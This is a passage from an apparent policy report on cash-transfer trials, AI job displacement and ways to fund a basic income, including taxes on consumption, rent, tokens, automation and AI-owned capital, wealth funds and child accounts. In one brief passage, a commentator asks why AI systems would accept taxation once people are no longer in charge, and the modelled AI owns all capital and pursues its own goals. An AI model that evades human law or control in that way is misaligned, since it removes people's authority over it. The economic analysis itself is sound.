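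Iran's payments were much larger relative to income. When the government cut subsidies for energy and bread in late 2010, it began paying cash to almost every household, initially worth about 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) followed households over time and found no evidence that the cash reduced work overall, though an earlier version of their study found some decline among young people. But families were also paying more for fuel and bread, so a typical household gained far less than 29%. The government had fixed the payment in rials, so inflation then reduced its value. The study is weaker evidence about the effects of large increases in income than the size of the payment suggests.

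In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays everyone over 18 in the chosen villages, enough to cover basic food and a little more. The payments came to about 15% of what comparison villages spent. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed the villages after nearly two years for *Universal Basic Income* (2023). Total hours of work hadn't changed, but people had moved from wage work on farms to their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and their combined income after costs nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. Wages also rose, and workers from outside the villages seem to have taken the jobs that villagers left.

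### Spending, health and wellbeing

OpenResearch's recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the comparison group. Of this, $133 went on everyday goods and services such as food and transport, $44 on health, education and children, $41 on durable goods such as cars, $32 on housing and $34 on other things, including gifts. This spending accounts for 30% of the extra money they received. Reduced earnings account for another 28%, and recipients saved almost nothing, so more than 40% is unaccounted for. Vivalt and colleagues think much of it is spending that people forgot to report, a common problem in surveys. The German recipients gave nearly 8% of their payments to charity or to family and friends, according to Bohmann and colleagues.

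Wellbeing improved in every trial, at least at first. The Finnish recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, but only 31% of recipients and 20% of the others answered the survey. Stockton's recipients were less anxious and depressed after a year, but that advantage faded during the pandemic. OpenResearch's recipients were happier and less stressed in the first year but no different from the comparison group in the second and third. The payments didn't improve their physical health, even on biological measures. These recipients were somewhat more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often.

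In Germany the gains lasted, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a statement from the university where one of the trial's leaders works. One likely reason is that the German recipients lived alone, while the average OpenResearch household had three people. Shared equally, $950 a month is about $320 each, much less than €1,200. If household size is the reason, the American results underestimate how much a basic income paid to every household member would improve wellbeing, and probably also how much it would reduce work.

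Early analyses of the negative income tax experiments suggested that payments broke up marriages. This damaged support for the idea, although later researchers disputed the finding. OpenResearch found no effect on divorce or on whether people lived with a partner. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports little change in who makes decisions or who does which work at home.

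Kenyan villagers who received cash ate more protein and a wider variety of food, and reported less depression. The trial also gave adults in 71 other villages about $500 at once, roughly the total of two years of monthly payments. Their businesses grew at least as much as those of people paid monthly, but their mental health improved less. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who had put the lump sum into a business had nothing to fall back on if it failed.

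### Why the results differ

What people can do with cash depends on how poor they are. Before the Kenyan payments began, 85% of households had gone hungry at some point in the previous year, and few had a bank account. Someone there might know that a shop would make money but be unable to buy the first stock. Cash removes that obstacle, and the new shop then provides work. Americans on low incomes face fewer obstacles of this kind, and a few hundred dollars a month covers little of the cost of starting a business in Dallas. The Kenyan growth is therefore poor evidence for what a basic income would do in a rich country, but it could be relevant to poorer countries that might lose outsourcing work to AI.

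How long payments are promised to last also matters. GiveDirectly paid the same monthly amount in 80 more villages but promised it for only two years. When Banerjee and colleagues surveyed the villages, both groups had received about the same amount of money, yet businesses had grown more where people expected another decade of payments. People who expect payments to continue for years have more reason to save up for something big.

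The comparison group determines what a trial measures. Finland's trial compared two ways of paying the same benefit, so it did not measure the effect of giving unemployed people more money. OpenResearch's trial compared a large payment with a token one. It excluded people who received disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments might have made them lose that support, so its results don't show how a basic income would affect them.

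### How far the results apply to mass displacement

These trials now feature in the debate about AI. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) discusses pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) argues that OpenResearch's results challenge the claim that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That is a fair reading, given that work fell by 1.3 hours a week. But all of these trials took place in economies very different from one in which AI has taken over much of the work.

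**Jobs were available.** The OpenResearch payments coincided with rapid wage growth for low-paid Americans. People who stopped working could expect to find another job, and after the payments ended the employment gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. If work were scarce, a fall in labour supply would also reduce output much less. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who want work and 1,000 jobs. If a payment leads 41 people to stop working, as OpenResearch's estimate implies, the town loses what they produced. If AI has left only 800 jobs, employers can still fill all of them after 41 people stop looking, and the number of unemployed people falls from 200 to 159.

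This works only if the remaining applicants can do the jobs. A town with far too many clerks and too few nurses would still miss the nurses who cut their hours. It would matter who stopped working even in the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, where extra capital investment makes up for all the lost work and having 6% fewer workers doesn't reduce total output.

The payments were temporary, and standard economic theory predicts that people who know a payment will stop after three years save most of it. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, under this theory, their recipients should have saved about 90% and spent only $95 more a month. Instead, the recipients seem to have used nearly all the money as it came in, on purchases or time off. That makes the trial a better guide to a permanent payment than the theory implies.

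Quitting a career is a bigger step than working fewer hours, and few people would do it for a payment that ends in three years. In the largest negative income tax experiment, in Seattle and Denver, families enrolled for five years cut their work more than families enrolled for three. A permanent basic income would therefore probably reduce work in a rich country by more than OpenResearch found, but nobody has measured how much more.

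The thousand people paid in and around Dallas and Chicago were too few to affect wages, rents or what people think of someone without a job. A national payment could change all three. In Kenya, where whole villages were paid, Banerjee and colleagues found no significant change in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a meaningful rise. Villagers' estimates of what their land was worth rose by more than the money they had received. Some of this increase reflects new buildings and other improvements, and some probably reflects a belief that buyers would now pay more to live there. A similar increase in a rich country would add to the worry that a national payment would raise rents.

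**Nobody was taxed to fund the trials.** Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' lower earnings cost the government about 4 cents in lost tax for each dollar paid out, because their tax rates were low. Under the flat 30% tax in the three-person example, the same fall in earnings would cost about 8 cents. That figure leaves out how people would respond to the tax itself.

High earners might work more or less in response to a 30% tax on earnings. In the OpenResearch trial, people with higher incomes at the start cut back on work more when they received money, which fits studies of lottery winners. If the reverse also holds, high earners might work more to make up for money lost to the tax, but keeping less of each hour's pay would push them to work less. The negative income tax experiments come closest to testing such a tax, because families lost part of the payment as they earned more,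 but those families had low incomes. Iran's scheme was funded by higher household energy prices, which don't reduce the reward for work in the same way as a tax on earnings.

Most recipients also hadn't just lost their livelihood. For OpenResearch's typical household, $1,000 a month came on top of wages, whereas a displaced worker might have to live mainly on the payment. The closest evidence comes from Kenya, where the same researchers surveyed the villages again by phone during the pandemic, a shock to the whole economy. The new businesses had lost their extra income, but hunger rose less in the villages that received payments than in those that didn't.

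Cash may also do less to replace what people lose with a job besides income. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews the German payments and a job guarantee in the Austrian town of Marienthal, both of which the economist Max Kasy helped evaluate. According to INET Oxford, participants in the job guarantee felt more valued and more in control of their lives, and had more people to rely on. The German payments also improved wellbeing, but most recipients already had jobs, so comparing the two trials can't show which kind of help would suit displaced workers better.

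### A trial for workers displaced by AI

In March 2026, two American nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began paying $1,000 a month to people who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI, through a scheme called the AI Dividend. The payments last a year and go to between 25 and 50 people, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. The organisers started with $300,000, enough for 25 people, and hoped to distribute $3 million by the end of 2026 with contributions from the big AI companies. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) objects to calling this a basic income because the payments go only to a selected group.

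The AI Dividend can help its recipients, and their experiences may show what displaced workers need most, but the program is too small to settle how cash affects their chances of finding work. With 50 recipients, chance alone could produce an employment gap of about 14 percentage points, even against a very large comparison group. That is more than three times the effect OpenResearch found. The planned $3 million would pay 250 people for a year, and chance could still produce a gap of about six points. Detecting a four-point effect would take more than 600 recipients and more than $7 million a year.

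## Paying for it when wages are a smaller tax base

Most of the tax revenue that could fund a basic income today comes from pay. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. If AI lowers the share of national income that goes to workers, that revenue shrinks relative to the economy just when more people need support.

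If the government taxes all pay at a single rate, its revenue as a share of output is

*R* / *Y* = *t* × *s*

where *t* is the tax rate and *s* is the labour share.

| Labour share | Revenue from a 25% tax on pay, as a share of output | Tax rate that would raise 15% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 40% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 150% |

If pay is only a tenth of output, a tax on pay cannot raise 15% of output, which is roughly what a basic income of $15,000 would cost in the United States in 2030. The limit is slightly below a tenth, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a tax on pay can raise at most *s* / (1 + *εs*) of output, where *s* is pay's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay. With *ε* at 0.5, the tax can raise at most 46% of output when pay is 60% of output, but only 9.5%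 when pay is 10%.

Output may also be growing, which would reduce the problem. If the labour share fell from 60% to 10% while output grew sixfold, total pay would stay the same and a wage tax would raise as many dollars as before. That would be enough for a fixed payment, but not for one that keeps pace with incomes.

### Taxing what people spend

In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages. In the post-labour stage, people still own the machines and spend the income, but few earn much of it by working. In the AGI-centred stage, AI systems also absorb a growing share of what the economy produces.

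For the post-labour stage, they favour taxes on consumption. A 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on their wages plus a one-off 20% tax on the wealth they already hold, since $100 buys $80 of goods either way. Unlike a wage tax, it therefore also taxes people who live off their shares.

A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the reward for saving. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $1,250 can buy $1,000 of goods today. If they save the money for a year at 5%, they can buy $1,050 of goods, which is still a 5% gain. A 40% tax on investment returns would cut that gain to 3%. Korinek and Lockwood would tax ordinary investment returns only if evasion or administrative costs kept the consumption tax too low.

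American governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax, and consumption is about two-thirds of income, so raising all of that money through a consumption tax would take a rate of 37.5%. Adding a basic income that costs 15% of output would push the rate to 60%. At that rate, a $15,000 payment would buy only about $9,400 worth of goods at pre-tax prices, so the government would have to raise the payment, and then raise the tax again to fund it.

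A sudden 37.5% tax would also cut what existing savings can buy by 27%, including the savings of pensioners who already paid income tax on the money. Dynan and colleagues suggest exempting a moderate amount of consumption, so that the tax falls mainly on people with a lot of capital. One advantage they see is that a government that acts late can still tax AI gains that owners have made but not yet spent.

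Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rent, the return above what an investor needs to go ahead. A company that would build a data centre for an 8% return and expects 20% will still build it if the government taxes the extra 12 points. Land, radio spectrum, rare-earth deposits, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits could all be sources of rent in an AI economy.

Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. If an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail while one returns $12 billion, the successful company seems to have made an enormous rent. But the investor has earned 20% overall, and a heavy tax on the one success would make the ten investments unattractive as a group.

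### Compute taxes and token taxes

Compute taxes fall on chips and data centres. Korinek and Lockwood oppose these taxes in the post-labour stage because they raise the price of productive equipment, and compare them to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the buyer is the final user. A 10% tax on a household's chatbot is an ordinary consumption tax. But if a drug company pays 10% extra for the tokens it uses in research, it uses AI less than it otherwise would, and patients then pay sales tax on a price that already includes the token tax.

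The AI that displaces workers is mostly AI that businesses use, so this exemption would free most of it from the token tax. An insurer that replaced its claims clerks with AI would pay no token tax. The government would collect money only when the insurer's customers bought policies or its owners spent their profits.

Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which has an interest in avoiding compute taxes. But the case against taxing business equipment rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have also argued for an exception, because a tax on robots could encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. This would stop working once human labour had lost most of its value.

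### Taxing AI systems that own capital

Revenue from a consumption tax depends on the share of output that people consume. If that share fell from two-thirds to a fifth because AI companies reinvested nearly everything, a 37.5% tax would raise 7.5% of output instead of 25%. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then have to tax AI capital directly.

In their model of this stage, an AI system owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax that takes a fixed percentage of the system's capital each year. Suppose that, after the system's spending but before tax, its capital grows from $100 trillion to $120 trillion in a year. A 4% tax collects $4.8 trillion and lets the capital grow by 15%. A 10% tax collects $12 trillion, but the capital grows by only 8%. If this continues, the 4% tax collects more per year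 than the 10% tax after about 15 years.

The best rate in the model equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4% a year. It doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals. But this result relies on a convenient assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value faster, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate in this example is about 11%, which would take nearly two-thirds of the system's yearly growth. The 4% figure is therefore better read as a low estimate than as a recommendation.

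The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl, who commented on a draft of Korinek and Lockwood's paper, thinks the taxes themselves would be less of a break with the past than they suggest. He notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that most rich countries already tax consumption, and that taxes on capital are common even though theory often advises against them. He thinks such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that would grow if a few owners of AI became extremely rich.

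He is more worried about displaced workers, and would rather spend the money on large work subsidies than on a basic income. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others. The refugee-camp experiment in Bangladesh gives their view some support. Most people with jobs there were willing to keep working unpaid for a time, so having a job available mattered more to them than a financial incentive to take it.

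Weinzierl also asks why AI systems would let people tax them if people were no longer in charge. Korinek and Lockwood's model does not address this question, because it assumes that the government can collect the tax and that AI obeys the law even when pursuing its own goals.

### Why gains to capital bring in less tax

A shift of income from wages to capital would reduce tax revenue long before AI systems owned anything. Dynan and colleagues estimate the effect in the most severe of their four scenarios, in which the economy is 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. Without the extra growth, the Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

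| Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years | Difference from the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no extra growth) | 175% of GDP | – |
| Workers and capital owners in the top fifth | 81% of GDP | −94 points |
| Only capital owners in the top fifth | 126% of GDP | −49 points |

Economic growth is the same in the last two rows, but the tax rate differs. The highest-earning fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax. Dynan and colleagues put the rate on the extra capital income at 15%, in four steps:

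1. New investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile face a rate of about 10%, partly because companies can deduct the cost of equipment.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%, which combines the 21% corporate tax with an effective capital gains rate of 9%.
3. If half of the new income is of each kind, the average is 19%.
4. Tax evasion reduces this to about 15%.

Even the 49 points may be too optimistic. In the mildest scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower, but 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP, and Congress has usually let most spending grow with the economy. The estimates also include no new help for displaced workers. A basic income costing 15% of output would use up 49 points in just over three years.

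This is the main argument for taxing capital more heavily. By the same arithmetic, a 25.9% tax on the new capital income would recover the missing 45 points if owners didn't change their behavior in response. If capital received 90% of income, a 15% tax on it would raise 13.5% of output. The basic income alone would cost more than that unless output had grown a lot. Dynan and colleagues add that higher taxes would limit the political power of the very rich.

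Much of this wouldn't require a new kind of tax. Dynan and colleagues cite Zachary Liscow, who would return the top income tax rate and the corporate rate to earlier, higher levels and end a rule that benefits heirs. Under that rule, if someone dies owning shares that have risen from $1 million to $10 million, nobody ever pays income tax on the $9 million gain. They also cite an estimate that Californian billionaires paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025.

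Higher tax rates on capital income would discourage some saving and investment, and owners can also move capital abroad. Suppose a country doubles its rate from 15% to 30%. If a quarter of the taxable income leaves, revenue still rises by 50%. If half of it leaves, revenue stays the same and the country has lost investment.

How easily companies can avoid a tax on capital depends on the asset. A company can shift profits from software or patents to a low-tax country fairly easily, but it can't move a finished data centre or the land under it. Countries could limit the lost revenue by agreeing on minimum tax rates. Consumption taxes have less of this problem, because most people won't emigrate to avoid them.

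### Could AI profits alone fund a basic income?

Some people hope that AI will become so productive that existing taxes on its profits can pay for a basic income. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to pay each American adult $12,000 a year, or about 11% of GDP in total. He assumes that no new jobs appear. He estimates that AI would pass this threshold around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, and around 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

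The budget condition behind the threshold is simple:

*B* = *Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *R*

Here *B* is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the share of capital income that the government receives, *c* is the part lost to operating costs, and *R* is capital income as a share of GDP. Nayebi sets *Θ* at 14.5%, based on estimates of the effective corporate tax rate, and *c* at 50% or 60%, based partly on a report on OpenAI's profit margins. With these values, the government keeps only 6% or 7% of capital income.

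| Government's share of capital income | Operating costs | Capital income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 60% | 190% |
| 14.5% | 50% | 152% |
| One-third | 50% | 66% |
| 14.5% | None | 76% |

Under Nayebi's main assumptions, no level of AI productivity would be enough to fund the basic income, because capital income can't exceed 100% of GDP. His formula gives a finite threshold because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed as AI improves and doesn't cap capital's share at 100%. The dates he derives from it therefore deserve no weight.

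His calculation for a government that takes a third of capital income doesn't have this problem. It gives a threshold of about three times existing productivity and requires capital's share of GDP to rise from a little under half today to about two-thirds. But taking a third of all capital income would be a large tax increase. The last row, with no operating costs, may be fairer to his idea, since GDP already excludes most of what firms spend on supplies such as electricity.

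Every row also assumes that the government spends its whole share of capital income on the basic income, although that revenue currently pays for other things. If capital's share rose to 76%, revenue from taxes on pay would also fall by about half as a share of output, and the government would have to fill that gap before it paid anyone a basic income.

### Taxing automation to slow layoffs

Unlike the taxes discussed so far, which raise money after AI has displaced workers, an automation tax is meant to reduce the displacement itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that it could also make production more efficient, because each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when the workers it lays off spend less. Economists usually object that an automation tax makes production less efficient.

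Suppose ten companies supply half of everything their workers buy, and AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000. A company that replaces a worker saves $35,000 a year. If the worker makes up 30% of the lost pay from other sources, their income falls by $35,000, and the ten companies together lose $17,500 in sales. The company that replaced the worker loses only a tenth of that, or $1,750.

Each additional job is more expensive to automate than the last. Acting alone, each company keeps automating until the next job would cost $33,250 to convert, which is the saving from automating it minus the company's own lost sales. If the ten companies decided together, they would stop at $17,500. If conversion costs rise steadily, companies acting alone automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profit. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking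 it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated job by the amount of sales other companies lose as a result, $15,750 in this example. A tax on profits wouldn't change a company's decision to automate, because replacing the worker would still raise its after-tax profit. A basic income wouldn't change it either, because it adds the same amount to spending whether or not the company cuts the job. Wage insurance and successful retraining would help, because displaced workers would keep more of their spending power. If workers recovered 60% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the tax would fall to $9,000.

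The argument is sound within the model, but it depends heavily on how owners use the money the company saves. In the basic version, they spend none of it in the industry. If they spent half of the $35,000 there, they would fully replace the lost $17,500, at least for jobs that are easy to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect owners to replace less, because rich owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. But owners can also invest the money, for example in data centres, which creates demand elsewhere in the economy. Central banks can support demand by cutting interest rates, so the argument is strongest when rates are already close to zero.

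The model also overstates the loss. Its companies produce the same amount however weak demand becomes, so prices fall. The calculation leaves out what buyers who still have their incomes gain from those lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached the scale at which their effect would show up. At that scale, they would expect profits to fall in competitive industries during mass layoffs.

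An automation tax would also be hard to collect. The tax office would need to know which tasks a company had automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. But AI seems to have affected jobs mainly through slower hiring so far, and a new company that uses AI from the start has no earlier payroll to compare with. A country that acted alone could push the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest charges at the border, like those some governments plan or use for carbon, but it would be much harder to charge for the automation in an imported insurance policy than for the carbon in imported steel.

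## How public wealth funds and individual capital accounts work

A tax on capital takes part of the income from companies and machines but leaves them with their owners. A government can instead own some of the capital, or give people assets of their own. Existing schemes were not meant to replace wages, but they show how public and individual ownership work in practice.

| Scheme | Where the assets come from | Who votes the shares | What people receive |
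|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Part of the state's oil and mineral royalties | A state corporation | A yearly dividend and public services |
| Norway's oil fund | Oil and gas revenue | The central bank | Public services |
| Trump Accounts (US) | A federal deposit and family savings | The index fund's manager | An account they can use from 18 |
| Connecticut baby bonds | A state deposit | The state and its fund managers | Money for approved uses between 18 and 30 |
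| Child Trust Fund (UK, closed) | Government deposits and family savings | Usually the fund's manager | An account they can use from 18 |
| Employee stock ownership plans (US) | Company contributions | Mostly a trustee | The value of their shares when they leave or retire |

### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal, which the legislature can't spend. For leases issued after 1979, a law raises the share to 50%. A state corporation invests the money, and the Alaskans who receive dividends have no say in what it buys or how it votes its shares. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, after returning 12.4% over the year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

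Interest, company dividends and profits from selling investments go into a second account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The law caps the yearly withdrawal at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The average leaves out the most recent year, so legislators know the limit well in advance. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the withdrawal $4.0 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

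Alaska's politicians fight every year over how to divide that money. The state has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and the withdrawal provides about two-thirds of its general revenue, so larger dividends leave less for schools and health care. An old formula that is still in the law, tied to the fund's performance, would have paid about $3,800 a person in 2026, at a cost of nearly $2.5 billion. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that legislators may ignore it, as Smith (2026) explains in *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*. The governor proposed paying the full amount and drawing $1.8 billion from savings. The House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend. In May, negotiators from both chambers settled on $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, which they could afford because the war with Iran had raised oil prices, KSTK (2026) reported.

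Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the $1,200 dividend, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026), so the payments cost about $0.7 billion, less than a fifth of the year's $4.0 billion withdrawal. Even if the state had paid out the whole withdrawal and spent none of it on services, each recipient would have got about $6,700.

The dividend has been much less stable than the fund. Alaskans received $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and $1,312 in 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*. After inflation, the $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest since the dividend began in 1982, according to Sabbatini. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

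Legislators can also neglect the fund's principal, which they are supposed to top up from the reserve every year to make up for inflation. In the 2026 budget year they didn't, which left the principal about $1.5 billion short. The reserve held $10.6 billion of realised earnings beyond the next withdrawal, enough for two to three more withdrawals of the current size. If the reserve ran out, the state couldn't pay dividends or fund much of its budget, despite having tens of billions in the principal. The fund's trustees therefore want a constitutional amendment to merge the two accounts, which would protect most of the money and still allow a steady withdrawal.

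### Norway's oil fund

Norway puts all the state's net revenue from oil and gas into its wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Each year the government takes out enough to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending. In its 2026 budget, it expected to put in 521 billion kroner and take out 452 billion, according to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The withdrawal would have been 579 billion without temporary factors, mainly a change in the timing of tax payments. Withdrawals would then exceed deposits, and the fund would depend on investment returns to keep growing.

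The spending rule limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government put that return at 4% when it introduced the rule in 2001 and lowered it to 3% for the 2018 budget. It aims to spend only about 2.7% in normal years, so it can spend more in a recession and cut back slowly after a market crash. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, in 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026) puts this at $63.6 billion from a fund worth $2.3 trillion. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so the fund holds roughly $410,000 per person and the proposed spending is about $11,400 per person.

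The money pays for about a quarter of the national budget, and Norwegians receive no dividend. The lack of a dividend probably helps explain why the rule has lasted, because politicians still negotiate over the budget but don't have to cut a payment that people expect. Norway also collects high taxes on income and consumption, so it relies on its fund far less than Alaska does.

The fund invests only outside Norway. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, and its five largest holdings are Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, according to *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* (Vigsnæs and Tjoflot, 2026). Investment returns now make up about two-thirds of its value. If American AI companies took over work that Norwegians do now, Norway would get some of the profits as a shareholder. But the fund has little control over the companies. In 2025 its managers voted against Elon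 Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the other shareholders approved it.

The fund's size also exposes the budget to financial markets. Its value fell from more than 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April, before recovering. If a fall of 2,000 billion lasted, the government could withdraw 54 billion kroner less each year at a rate of 2.7%, a cut equal to about 2.5% of its spending. The rule lets the government spread such a cut over several years, but a crash in technology shares that lasted a decade would eventually mean higher taxes or fewer services.

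### How large an American fund would have to be

A fund that covered the whole cost of the $15,000 basic income would have to pay out $5.13 trillion a year. How large it must be depends on what share of it the government can safely pay out:

| Yearly payout | Fund needed | Fund per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Norway's rule) | $171 trillion | $500,000 |
| 4% | $128 trillion | $375,000 |
| 5% (Alaska's cap) | $103 trillion | $300,000 |

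American households had a combined net worth of about $180 trillion in late 2025, including homes and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve. A fund of $128 trillion would equal about 70% of that. Even confiscating the $13.3 trillion of shares owned by the richest 0.1% of households would provide only about a tenth of the money for the fund.

Such a fund would be worth nearly four times the country's projected 2030 output without AI. Relative to the economy, that is somewhat smaller than Norway's fund, which was worth about 4.9 times Norway's non-oil GDP in 2024, according to the IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025). But Norway had an enormous, easily taxed resource and a small population, and it still took almost three decades to build a fund that large.

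Suppose the United States put $1 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of current federal revenue, into a fund and paid nothing out. If the investments returned 5% a year after inflation, the fund would reach $128 trillion after 41 years. Doubling the contribution would shorten the time to 29 years.

AI might shorten the wait by raising returns. If returns rose to 10% and the government could safely pay out 8%, it would need only $64 trillion and could save that much in about 21 years. That still wouldn't help someone who lost their livelihood in 2030. To build a wage-replacing fund quickly, the government would have to take most of its assets from their current owners, which might cause legal and economic damage. It is much easier to start with a smaller fund. About $10 trillion would support a payment of $1,200 a year to everyone, roughly the size of Alaska's dividend.

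### Accounts for children

In July 2025 Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The federal government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and other children can have an account without the deposit. Berggruen and Gardels mistakenly say in *Universal Basic Capital* that every citizen under eight gets the deposit. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and nobody can withdraw money before the year the child turns 18.

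The money has to go into index funds of mostly American shares. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* objects that these accounts can't hold stakes in AI companies directly, and proposes widening both what they can hold and who can have one. Index funds do include publicly listed AI companies, so the restriction matters mainly for those that haven't yet gone public.

What $1,000 grows to depends on the return. Norway expects 3% after inflation from its mix of shares and bonds, while American shares have historically returned about 7%. These figures are in today's dollars:

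| Yearly return after inflation | Value at 18 | Value at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,700 | $5,900 |
| 5% | $2,400 | $18,700 |
| 7% | $3,400 | $57,900 |

At a 5% return, the deposit would be worth less than a fifth of one year's $15,000 basic income when the child turned 18. If the owner left it invested until age 60 and then withdrew 4% a year, it would pay about $750 a year.

A larger deposit could do much more for retirement. At the same 5% return, about $20,000 deposited at birth would grow to $375,000 by age 60, enough to pay $15,000 a year from then on. With around 3.6 million births a year, this would cost about $72 billion annually, much less than a basic income. But a child born in 2027 would not receive the first payment until 2087. Paying the same amount from age 18 would take a deposit of about $156,000 per child, or $560 billion a year, and would not help anyone already born.

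Family contributions could also widen the gap between rich and poor. If parents add the full $5,000 every year, the account reaches about $143,000 by age 18, about sixty times the $2,400 in an account with only the government's deposit. Berggruen and Gardels acknowledge that savings incentives mostly help people who can already save, and they cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. They also describe a proposal to make the government's $1,000 deposit an interest-free loan, which the child would repay at 18. With a 5% real return and 2% inflation, the child would keep about $1,700 of the $2,400.

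Connecticut's baby bonds go only to children from poorer families. The state invests up to $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Families can't add money. Between 18 and 30, recipients can use the money for education, a home or a business in Connecticut, or retirement savings. At a 5% return, $3,200 would grow to about $7,700 by age 18 and $13,800 by age 30. In 2023 the state set aside enough for twelve years of births, so legislators don't have to find new money every year, as Alaska's do for its dividend.

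Britain ran a similar scheme, the Child Trust Fund, for all children born from September 2002 to the start of January 2011. The government gave most babies £250 and those from poorer families £500, then ended the scheme to save money after the financial crisis. Berggruen and Gardels call it a clear success because 6.3 million accounts were opened and they were worth £9 billion by April 2023, of which the government had contributed only £2 billion.

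These figures are weak evidence that the scheme made people save more. The government opened an account itself if parents didn't, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of families' behaviour. The other £7 billion includes investment growth and money that some parents would have saved anyway. The average account was worth only about £1,400, and hundreds of thousands of young adults have never claimed theirs, often because they didn't know it existed. Ending the scheme stopped new deposits, but children who already had accounts kept them.

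### Employee ownership

Workers can also own part of the company that employs them. In the United States, they usually do so through an employee stock ownership plan. The company sets up a trust, which often borrows money to buy shares from the founder. The company repays the loan out of its earnings, and the trust gradually assigns the shares to workers' accounts, usually in proportion to their pay. Workers typically pay nothing. The trustee votes the shares on most matters, but workers vote on major decisions such as a merger. In the cooperatives of Spain's Mondragon Corporation, each worker-member has one vote.

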